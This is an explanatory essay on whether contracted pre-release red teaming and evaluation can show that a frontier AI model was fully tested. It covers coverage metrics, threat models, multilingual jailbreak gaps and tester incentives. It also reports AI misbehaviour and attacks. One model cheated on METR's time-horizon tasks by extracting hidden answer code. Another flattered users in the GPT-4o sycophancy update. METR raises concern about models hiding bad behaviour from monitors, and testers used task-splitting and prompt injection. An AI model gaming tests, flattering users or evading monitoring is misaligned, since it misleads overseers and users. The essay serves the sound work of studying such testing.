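# Can contracted pre-release testing show that a frontier AI model was fully tested?

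## Who tests a model before release, and what a complete test would mean

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Before release, its developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and for weaknesses in its safeguards against misuse. The developer's own staff do most of this work. Anthropic's staff ran the majority of evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Developers also bring in outside evaluators. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with them, while questions remain about the state of the science.

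An evaluation is a test or measurement of a model with a stated scoring method. Red teaming means attacking or provoking a model to find harmful behaviour or ways past its safeguards.

Test results help determine whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards go out with it, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains. Anthropic adds that when it calls a model safer than the previous one, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations somebody built. So when a developer announces that its hired testers found nothing alarming, an outsider may reasonably ask whether they ran every test the model needed. A developer can show that testers worked through a list, but it is much harder to show that the list included every test worth running.

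### One engagement from start to finish

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides a campaign into four steps: choose testers who suit its goals, decide which version of the model they get, give them instructions and an interface, and turn their reports into data and new evaluations. The developer then changes the model or its safeguards and publishes an account.

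The first step in testing a model is to set the scope by choosing one or more threat models, which describe who might use the model to cause which harm, by what means and with what resources. The developer's internal teams generally make the first choice because they have seen the early results, and outside experts may then refine or widen it. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave high priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and biased images.

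Testers usually get a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from a particular point in its training. The choice of checkpoint involves a trade-off. An early version without safeguards can reveal underlying abilities, but it may be clumsy to use and will not behave like the product. A version with every safeguard behaves like the product, except that some protections, such as the detection of abusive accounts, may operate fully only after release. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models' knowledge of biology, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for only eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. The filter for biological content was switched off, and neither checkpoint was quite the version the public would use.

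Testers may explore a model freely or follow structured instructions that set the areas to test and the format for reporting. Ahmad and colleagues describe a typical report as containing the prompt, the model's response, the type of harm, a severity rating and notes on how the tester arrived at the rating.

The developer must then decide which reports matter. Before GPT-5's release, two outside groups spent two weeks testing for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. They reported 47 findings, which yielded 10 notable issues, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI changed some safeguards before release and left other fixes for later.

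Deciding which reported breaks count as failures takes judgement. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic contracted to attack Fable 5.1, reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic's review set one aside because the model had found and patched a flaw, which company policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into parts that were each allowed. Four of those ten produced a working exploit, and in each case a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Whether those four count as failures depends on the policy, which Anthropic wrote.

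The last product is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It may list the versions the testers saw, the areas they covered and their backgrounds. The developer largely decides how much of this to include.

### The kinds of tester

A contracted tester is someone outside the developer's staff who is hired to test a model, either directly or, in many cases, through a vendor. Anthropic, for example, uses data-work platforms to find workers for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and for the routine job of choosing the better of two answers. How a developer hires, briefs and pays testers affects what they find.

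Individual subject experts bring knowledge that general testers lack. For GPT-5, OpenAI assembled 25 people from defence, intelligence and law enforcement to see how useful the model would be for planning violent attacks. They talked to GPT-5's reasoning model and its predecessor o3 side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated the new model safer in 65% of comparisons. Across all its testing campaigns for that release, OpenAI counted more than 400 outside testers and experts and more than 5,000 hours of work, an average of about twelve hours per person, though the time each person spent surely varied widely.

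Third-party evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that test the model or review the developer's tests, whether or not anyone pays them. Specialist evaluators use their own methods and sometimes their own benchmarks. SecureBio ran its standing sets of biology questions and tasks on GPT-5.5, and three of its PhD scientists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the checkpoints. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, accepts model access and computing credits from developers but no payment for its evaluations.

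Governments also have testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the minister responsible has defended that arrangement without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). techUK (2024), a trade association, noted early on that the institute did not intend its evaluations to certify models as "safe" or "unsafe".

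### What developers use outsiders for

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment, including independent evaluations and methodology reviews. In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own finding about, say, a model's skill at cyberattack. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI did its tests. OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI's staff had retrained the models to make them as dangerous as they could. Few outsiders could repeat such an expensive experiment, so the reviewers spent several weeks on its methods and results. OpenAI changed the experiment in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest.

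The third form is expert probing. Biologists, for instance, took a version of the model trained to answer any request, tried their own scenarios, and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which aims to stress-test particular safeguards. Assessors in all three forms sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers them payment, which never depends on the result.

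The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, groups third-party assessments by purpose in its report on them. Confirmation means checking whether the developer ran its own tests properly and whether its conclusions follow from the results. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation means bringing in outsiders to provide expertise or labour that the developer is short of, mostly not to check claims.

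The two schemes roughly match. OpenAI's methodology review is confirmation, its independent evaluations serve robustness, and expert probing is closest to supplementation. For someone reading a system card, the purpose of outside testing matters more than the number of testers, because several hundred testers can do a great deal of work without the developer asking any of them whether the test plan was good.

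### Execution, coverage and sufficiency

The question "Were all the needed tests run?" combines three questions, which a hypothetical testing campaign with invented figures helps to distinguish. A developer hires 40 contractors and divides them into two teams of 20, which work separately for 15 days without seeing each other's findings. The plan covers 120 combinations of 8 harm areas, 5 languages and 3 ways of using the model (a chat window, direct access for programmers, and an agent that operates software tools). By the last day, the testers have run 114 of them.

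Execution is whether the testers ran the planned tests as planned. In the invented campaign, it is 114 ÷ 120, or 95%. This question has a definite answer, which a complete and honest log can provide. If each entry gives the combination, the tester, the time, the checkpoint and the settings, anyone with access can check the entries against the plan. Verifying from outside that the log is complete and honest takes separate work.

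The words "as planned" matter because a test can take place and still go wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, and on 22 September OpenAI revised the model's scores on a set of health evaluations because it had misconfigured the earlier run. It also matters which tests are missing, which the invented campaign's 95% execution figure does not show. If the six absent combinations are scattered across the plan, the loss is probably small. If they all fall in one harm area, covering two of the five languages and all three ways of using the model, then two-fifths of the planned work on that harm never happened.

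Coverage is how much of what could go wrong the planned tests address. To put a percentage on it one would need to know the whole of what could go wrong, and the plan's 120 combinations are only the part that somebody thought of. Suppose a reviewer believes that the invented plan left something out:

| What the reviewer thinks the plan should have held | Combinations | Share that the 114 tests make up |
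|---|---|---|
| The plan as written | 8 × 5 × 3 = 120 | 95% |
| One more harm area | 9 × 5 × 3 = 135 | 84% |
| One more language | 8 × 6 × 3 = 144 | 79% |
| One more of each, and a fourth way of using the model | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 | 53% |

The testers did the same work in every row. The log gives no reason to prefer one row over another, because it has no entries for tests that nobody planned. The table also makes the campaign look better than it was, because it gives all combinations equal weight and treats the reviewer's own list as complete.

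Real assessments have limits of this kind, and careful assessors report them. SecureBio did not systematically test whether users could get around GPT-5.5's refusals, so it was unsure whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user. OpenAI skipped some safety evaluations on the version of GPT-5 that uses extra computing power because it judged the ordinary reasoning model's results to be strong proxies. That judgement may well have been right, but even a perfect record of the completed tests could not confirm it.

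Contracted pre-release testing cannot close every gap. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worried that further training might teach models to hide bad behaviour from monitoring instead of dropping it. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an assessor embedded in the company might have.

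Finally, the tests on a given risk are sufficient if they were numerous and strong enough to support the claim made from them. The invented campaign has 40 × 15 = 600 tester-days, which is a little over five days for each of the 114 combinations if spread evenly. Five days without a failure might be decent evidence that a casual user will not stumble on harmful instructions in an afternoon, but it is poor evidence that a skilled group would not find them in three months. So nobody can call the testing sufficient before knowing what the developer wants to conclude from it. The effort may also be uneven, because a combination that one tester spent twenty minutes on counts towards the 95% just as much as one that both teams worked on for a week.

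METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how tests can be run and still fail to support a conclusion. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR excluded those attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate became 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's most serious threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based that conclusion on other benchmark scores and the general trend.

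Outside review can help with all three questions, in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum notes that rerunning a developer's tests can reveal errors in the original run. A review of the methods looks for missing kinds of test, workflow or user, but cannot catch mistakes that appear only when the tests run. A reviewer can also examine the whole argument from the results to the safety claim, where one common fault the Forum lists is treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. These last two kinds of review depend on the reviewer knowing enough to notice what is missing. The Forum acknowledges that even expert teams might miss a new line of attack, and that the most dangerous ones may surface only after release, when a far more varied group of people starts trying.

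## Writing the list of tests a model needs

Another planner could have made different choices at each step that led to the invented campaign's plan of 120 combinations. Planners usually start with threat models, then choose areas of harm, then the routes someone could take to each harm, and finally the combinations of harm and route that testers will try.

### From threat models to combinations

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sets out two sample threat models under the same headings: the AI system, its privileges, the people involved, the vulnerability, the potential damage and a possible defence. In one, an AI office assistant can read and send email and see a company's private data. An attacker sends it a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant passes the data on. In the other, a user with no legal training asks a chatbot for legal advice, gets false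 information and relies on it in court. Testers who only imitate attackers would miss the second case, because nobody in it intends harm.

The threat model determines which tests are in scope and which responses count as failures. A narrow threat model gives testers a definite target to examine in depth, while a broad one leaves more room for unexpected findings but makes the results harder to judge. CSET compares the choice to a bank deciding how to equip the people it hires to test its vault. Lockpicks and rope would help them break into the building, while personnel files would help them talk an employee into opening the door. If the bank equips them for the wrong threat, their failure to get in may give it a false sense of security.

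Next the planner lists areas of harm and ranks them. Ranking by the worst possible outcome puts biological weapons near the top, while ranking by the number of people affected moves bad medical and legal advice up the list. Both are defensible, and a law may require the list to include certain risks regardless. The planner also decides how finely to divide the list. For example, "cyberattack" can be one area or twenty. One broad area keeps the plan short but can be marked as tested after a few easy tests, whereas twenty narrow areas show what hasn't been tested but take much more work.

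Routes to a harm differ in the language of the request, the length of the conversation, and the tools and documents the model can access. Developers learn most about everyday risk by testing common routes, but need unusual ones to learn more about determined attackers. The testers' software often limits which routes they test. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and found that each one's design amounts to a built-in threat model. Nvidia's Garak, for example, has a fixed set of prompts and concentrates on prompt injection. It is quick to run but may miss what happens in a long conversation. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets testers build almost any test, but they must supply the data and write the code, so a team without programmers may have to accept the threat model built into another tool.

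The last step is to choose which combinations to test. Testing all of them is easiest to defend, but the number of combinations grows fast. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications that use language models, treats the full set as infeasible for its longer list of features. A common compromise is the covering array, which *TestifAI* (2026) describes as a minimal set of tests that includes every pair of values, or every group of three or more if the tester has the resources.

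For the invented plan, 40 tests would cover every pair. The planner tests each of the 8 harm areas once in each of the 5 languages, which takes 8 × 5 = 40 tests, and rotates the three ways of using the model through them so that each way is paired with every harm area and every language. These are a third of the 120 tests needed to cover every full combination. But if a failure appears only with one particular combination of harm area, language and way of using the model, the smaller plan has a two-in-three chance of missing it.

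What counts as "every pair" depends on how the planner divides up what is being tested, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. Suppose the planner treats the 8 harm areas as 4 kinds of harm at 2 levels of severity. The two longest lists now have 5 and 4 entries, and 20 tests are enough to cover every pair. Those 20 tests cannot include all 40 pairings of harm area and language that the earlier plan covered, but the developer could truthfully report complete pairwise coverage with either plan.

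### Stopping rules for ordinary software

None of these steps shows when the list is long enough. Software engineers have worked on that problem for half a century. They call a rule for deciding whether testing may stop an "adequacy criterion". *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) quotes an earlier complaint that the two criteria most common in practice, stopping when the scheduled time runs out and stopping when every test passes, are "meaningless and counterproductive". The invented campaign used the first, since it ended on day 15.

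Weyuker's example of a better criterion is branch adequacy, which a set of tests meets if it sends the program down every branch at least once. A branch is a path the program can take at a decision point. In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May list several alternatives, such as running every statement or every complete path from start to finish. Another is mutation testing, which plants artificial faults in the program and counts how many the tests detect.

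Passing such a test set does not prove a program correct. Suppose a postal program should charge extra for parcels of 20 kilograms or more, but the programmer wrote "more than 20". Tests with parcels of 10 and 30 kilograms run both branches and produce the right prices, but do not reveal the mistake at exactly 20 kilograms.

Goodenough and Gerhart's *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) proved that tests can, in principle, show that a program has no errors if the criterion for choosing them is both valid and reliable. A criterion is valid if, for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies the criterion would reveal it. It is reliable if a program that passes one such test set passes them all. Under a criterion with both properties, an error would make the program fail some satisfying test set and therefore all of them, so passing any one shows that the program has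 no errors. But as Zhu and colleagues recount, researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion is both valid and reliable.

Weyuker therefore set weaker requirements for a criterion. It should measure how well someone has tested a program, and every program should have some test set that satisfies it. It should not always require testing every possible input, and adding tests should never make an adequate set inadequate. Branch adequacy fails even the requirement that every program have a test set that satisfies it, because some programs contain branches that no input can reach. No general method can identify all such branches, so a tester who has covered 80% of a program's branches may not know whether the other 20% need more tests or are unreachable.

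High coverage is also limited evidence that a test suite catches faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found a moderate to high correlation between how much code a test suite runs and how many faults it catches. The correlation was typically low to moderate once they controlled for the number of tests in the suite, according to the conclusions quoted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021).

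Despite these faults, branch coverage gives a programmer a finite list that comes from the program itself, so it does not depend on what the tester thinks of. A language model has no such list. Its software performs much the same operations whatever the prompt, so a single conversation may run nearly every relevant line. The differences in behaviour come from billions of learned numbers, which nobody wrote as branches. There is also no specification in Weyuker's sense, which would give the correct output for every input in its scope. A developer's policy on harmful content leaves far more to judgement.

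### Counting neurons instead of branches

Researchers tried to find a substitute inside the network. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, that each produce a number in response to an input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold on at least one test. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so the measure seemed to show how much of a network even a large test set had missed.

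The percentage of neurons covered depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) gives a small example in which one input covers four of six neurons (67%) at a threshold of 0, but only one (17%) at 0.75. A bigger problem is that higher coverage did not reliably lead to more failures found. The researchers altered two attack methods to raise coverage, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks that classified images or steered cars. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive link between coverage and finding defects, and 33 showed a negative link.

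*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested why earlier results looked better. Those studies used tests from methods that search for inputs that fool a network, and that search probably found the faults, regardless of coverage. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues found that retraining networks on tests that had raised coverage made them no better than retraining on tests that had not.

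That work was on images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried seven coverage measures on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They altered the wording of inputs, and compared alterations that made a model err with alterations that did no harm. The harmful ones added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones, so most of the gain came from the inputs being new. The measures were better at judging diversity. They tracked how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly the inputs covered different categories in 30 of 33. So a developer might use a coverage measure to find out that a thousand prompts are near copies of one another, but it is little help in judging whether those prompts would expose a failure. The models are also old and small by 2026 standards, and the method requires access to the network's internals, which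 outside testers often lack.

A newer measure, which rises as the neurons' outputs become more spread out, does not work as a stopping rule. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, give the example of one neuron and two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the tester has done more testing. The measure's inventors proposed ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by as much as 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The score also has no maximum, so no value corresponds to 100%.

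*RACC* (2026) adapts the idea to safety testing by measuring the internal patterns that appear when a language model processes harmful requests. Finding those patterns requires a sample of harmful prompts from the categories the tester cares about, so the tester still has to write a list of harms.

### The same requests in six languages

Planners can easily overlook language as a route to unsafe responses. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, in English and five other languages. One program translated the requests and another labelled each response safe or unsafe. The whole experiment ran on a laptop in about two hours.

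Gaikwad left out 25 requests for copyrighted text because they measured ability more than safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics, for example, but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. The other 75 comprised 50 standard requests and 25 contextual ones, which come with background material. These are the numbers of unsafe responses, worked out from Gaikwad's percentages:

| Language | Standard (of 50) | Contextual (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
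|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

An English-only campaign would have found no unsafe responses. In the other languages, 35 of 375 responses (9.3%) were unsafe. Gaikwad used Fisher's exact test to assess whether chance could explain this result. If language made no difference, the 35 unsafe responses would fall at random among all 450, and the probability that none would be in English is 0.0013.

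That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the test treats the 450 responses as independent when they come from the same 75 requests. A request that gets an unsafe response in one language may well get one in others, and the 35 unsafe responses could come from as few as ten requests. Comparing English with one language at a time avoids this problem. Eight requests got unsafe responses in Swahili but not in English, and none did the reverse. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of that result would be 1 in 256. For Tagalog, with five such requests, it would be 1 in 32. The difference still looks real, but the evidence for it is less strong.

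The rates for single languages are very uncertain. For contextual requests in Yoruba, the rate is 24%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 43.4%. It is based on six responses that a program labelled unsafe and no Yoruba speaker has checked. Gaikwad partly checked the translations by recalculating the rates with only the requests on which two translation programs roughly agreed, and no language's rate moved by more than 2.4 percentage points. Gaikwad did no similar check on the labelling. If the labelling program is worse at judging Yoruba than English, some of the difference between their rates could come from the program rather than the model. Gaikwad presents the result as an existence proof and does not try to separate these causes.

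Adding ten languages to the invented plan would increase it from 8 × 5 × 3 = 120 combinations to 8 × 15 × 3 = 360. The 114 tests that the contractors ran would then cover 32% of the plan instead of 95%. Spreading the campaign's 600 tester-days over all 360 combinations would allow about 1.7 days for each, compared with a little over five for each original test. To keep the original depth, the same 40 people would need about 47 days instead of 15. The developer could switch to covering every pair, which takes 8 × 15 = 120 tests, but would then try each harm in each language through only one way of using the model. Fifteen languages would also be a small fraction of those in which people may write to a chatbot.

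### Searching a list and noticing what it lacks

Gaikwad accepts that automated attackers find more vulnerabilities than human testers on several benchmarks, and do so more cheaply, but does not conclude that human evaluators are becoming dispensable. Benchmark designers choose the harms, attacks and settings in advance. Automation searches that fixed set faster, but searching an English-language list faster will not reveal that other languages are missing from it. People usually need to know the place or community where a kind of harm occurs to notice that the list omits it.

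Gaikwad finds precedents in two older fields. One is cryptography, where academics spent roughly two decades judging systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. Researchers from other backgrounds later showed that an attacker could recover a secret key from how long an operation took or how much current it drew. Automated analysis of the mathematics kept improving but never produced such attacks.

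The US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In each of these cases, the tests were sound for the people or attacks they included but did not reveal problems with those they left out.

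Incidents after release can show a developer which tests were missing from the list, and the developer can then add them. Gaikwad agrees that this works to some extent, and notes that an earlier study broke GPT-4's safeguards through other languages 79% of the time in 2023, compared with 9.3% in the new experiment (though on a different model with a different method). But databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so the developer is less likely to learn of harm to people whom that news rarely covers, and faster patching does not help with problems nobody has reported. The developer also wants to find the most severe harms before the first incident.

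The claim about automation also has limits, because automated red teaming need not replay a fixed list. In *CART* (2026), each test helps to choose the next, and wherever a baseline was available, this approach found more failures than replaying the same starting cases. It still needs a starting set and a way to recognise failures, but it can produce tests that differ from the starting cases to some extent. Gaikwad also names results that would count against the argument, such as an automated attacker that works from an English-centred list and finds harms specific to other cultures as often as evaluators from those cultures do.

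The six-language experiment does not test that, because it changed the language but kept HarmBench's list of harms, and programs did all the translating and labelling. It supports the narrower point that a plan can miss real failures by leaving out a language. It also shows that the missing test can be easy to run once somebody has thought of it.

### The missing test for GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update passed the company's pre-release review.

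OpenAI had done plenty of testing. Its evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness generally looked good. Its safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users and on answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

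No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company's published principles for model behaviour also discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related questions such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI's own expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, came closest to catching the sycophancy. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against the update's good scores. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

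The trial with users was a poor check on this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial used the same ratings as one of its measures, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well. OpenAI also suspected that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Testing changes one at a time can miss such a problem, just as testing harms and languages separately can miss a failure that occurs only when a particular harm and language are combined.

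OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Use after release had exposed the gap within days, as the objection to Gaikwad would predict. But many users could see this fault and complain about it. A few days of use would be much less likely to expose a rare failure, or one that a user had reason to conceal.

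Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over qualitative signals even when the measurements look good. It also acknowledged that it had not focused enough on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Weyuker warned in 1986 against testing a program only for its expected users, because people tend to end up using features that are "never going to be used."

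### The system around the model

Some of what went wrong with GPT-4o lay outside the model the testers saw. OpenAI found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, and overruling the uneasy testers was a management decision. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that current practice is weakest at catching such problems. In their view, red teaming began as a way to question a whole plan, first in military exercises and later in computer security, and AI developers have narrowed it to finding flaws in a finished model.

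They propose testing at two levels. Model-level testing looks for the model's limits and failures, as most red teams already do. System-level testing covers seven stages of an AI product's life: first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, a red team might ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During design it would ask how people might rely on the product too much, and during maintenance whether anyone would notice a gradual decline in its behaviour. Threat models should also cover interactions among several AI agents, which may produce faults that no agent shows alone.

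The proposal includes no experiment showing that such teams find more serious problems. Majumdar and colleagues warn that methods from computer security may not transfer fully to AI, and that the work would be hard to coordinate. The proposal would also make the list of tests much longer, but it draws attention to omissions that prompting the model would not reveal. A contractor who receives a checkpoint for a week can discover that the model flatters people, but has little chance to question the training signal that caused the flattery, or to be present when managers decide whether a tester's unease should delay the release.

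## Hiring, briefing and paying the people who test

In the invented campaign, a careless test counts the same as a thorough one toward the 95% completion figure. How hard testers try depends partly on whom the developer hires, what it asks them to do and how it pays them.

### Crowd workers and experts

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early crowd of testers in unusual detail. Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States, 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers tried to get language models to say harmful things in conversation, then rated their own success from 0 to 4.

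About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. The workers also differed widely in skill. Neither fact changed the study's main comparison of models, but both matter to someone reading a system card. A total such as OpenAI's 400 testers for GPT-5 doesn't show how many people did most of the testing.

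Crowd workers may also be unable to judge what they find. Some of Anthropic's crowd workers asked the model for instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine, and the researchers did not know whether the workers knew enough chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. Experts can tell, but they have blind spots too. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One had brought in psychologists to help with a therapy chatbot. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or annoyed when a chatbot asked the questions. Training also affects how people understand the job. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets and found that their disciplines influenced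 whether they treated red teaming as exploration or as classification.

A tester's personal background may matter too. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people attacked a model in 8,360 conversations. When the task was to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race or gender, members of that group made half of the attacks and outsiders made the rest, but their success did not differ significantly.

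Background did affect how people judged the results. Members of the targeted group said that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. The difference for stereotypes was small enough to be due to chance. The paper gives two different outsider rates for both rules together, 30% and 39%, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. A mixed group of testers may therefore be most useful for recognising failures, at least for hate speech in English.

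Some researchers do not know who their testers are. For *SURE* (2026), a safety dataset, researchers hired crowd workers through a data company that did not have to share the workers' characteristics. The researchers relied on detailed guidelines to keep the workers' backgrounds from affecting the data. Weidinger and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that guidelines are enough.

### Open exploration or assigned targets

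Ganguli and colleagues gave their workers a few example topics and otherwise let them choose. This produced some surprises, including a small group of subtle attempts to draw out misinformation. But nobody tried to get malicious code, although the models' training data included Python programs. The researchers had considered suggesting it but decided not to because they feared limiting people's creativity. Anthropic's own staff also found a type of attack missing from the crowd's data: asking the model to play a malevolent character.

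Weidinger and colleagues assigned testers specific targets instead. A program wrote each set of instructions by picking a rule to break, a level of aggression, a kind of use, such as searching for information, and, where relevant, a demographic group. The tester chose the topic. The researchers then sorted these conversations by subject, along with samples from Anthropic's crowd and from a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference. The assigned conversations were mostly about the intended subjects and were no more clustered than the others, so open instructions had not produced broader coverage. The comparison used completed datasets from different models and testers, which makes it weaker evidence than an experiment.

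The same analysis included conversations that users of a real system had flagged as undesirable. The largest group of these concerned advice and recommendations, which testers had hardly touched:

| Source of the conversations | Number in the sample | About advice and recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by real users | 3,165 | 954 (30%) |
| Anthropic's crowd, open instructions | 3,767 | 20 (0.5%) |
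| DEF CON event | 3,883 | 16 (0.4%) |
| STAR, assigned targets | 3,976 | 52 (1.3%) |

Many of the flagged answers may have been merely unhelpful, and the sorting method may pick up differences in style as well as subject. Still, neither kind of instruction led many testers to ask for advice, the use that OpenAI admitted neglecting before the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Assigned targets can also be too narrow. Ren and colleagues interviewed one person whose team of four at a social media company divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Another interviewee tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand banned terms. A tester can finish such a list without checking whether the model expresses the same harm in other words. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that experts who feel constrained by assigned targets should treat them as starting points. In the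 invented campaign, testers might spend four days a week on assigned combinations and the fifth on whatever seems most promising.

### What each way of paying rewards

| Payment | What it rewards | What is likely to go undone |
|---|---|---|
| By the hour | Staying with a difficult problem | Any of it, if nobody checks the work |
| By the attempt | Many short, similar attempts | Long conversations and attacks that need preparation |
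| By the accepted finding | Failures that are easy to find and prove | Hard targets, and records of what did not work |
| By bounty (a large prize for a serious flaw) | Persistence by people who can afford to earn nothing | Routine checks and minor failures |

Paying testers by the attempt can encourage repetitive attacks. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and some workers used templates, such as one asking for an insulting term for a certain group that starts with a certain letter. By changing the group and the letter, a worker could produce dozens of attacks with almost no thought. Ganguli and colleagues attributed this to the incentive to finish more tasks per hour. Weidinger and colleagues paid for time, at a local living wage, so that there was "no incentive to rush". But neither team compared two payment schemes on similar workers,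 so the case for paying by time rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

Paying testers by the finding steers them away from hard problems. Suppose a developer pays $20 for each accepted finding, and a tester can produce ten easy ones a day, earning $200. If the tester instead looks for a serious flaw, with a 5% chance of finding it on any given day, the search will take 20 days on average. The easy work would have earned $4,000 in that time, so the serious finding must pay $4,000 to match it.

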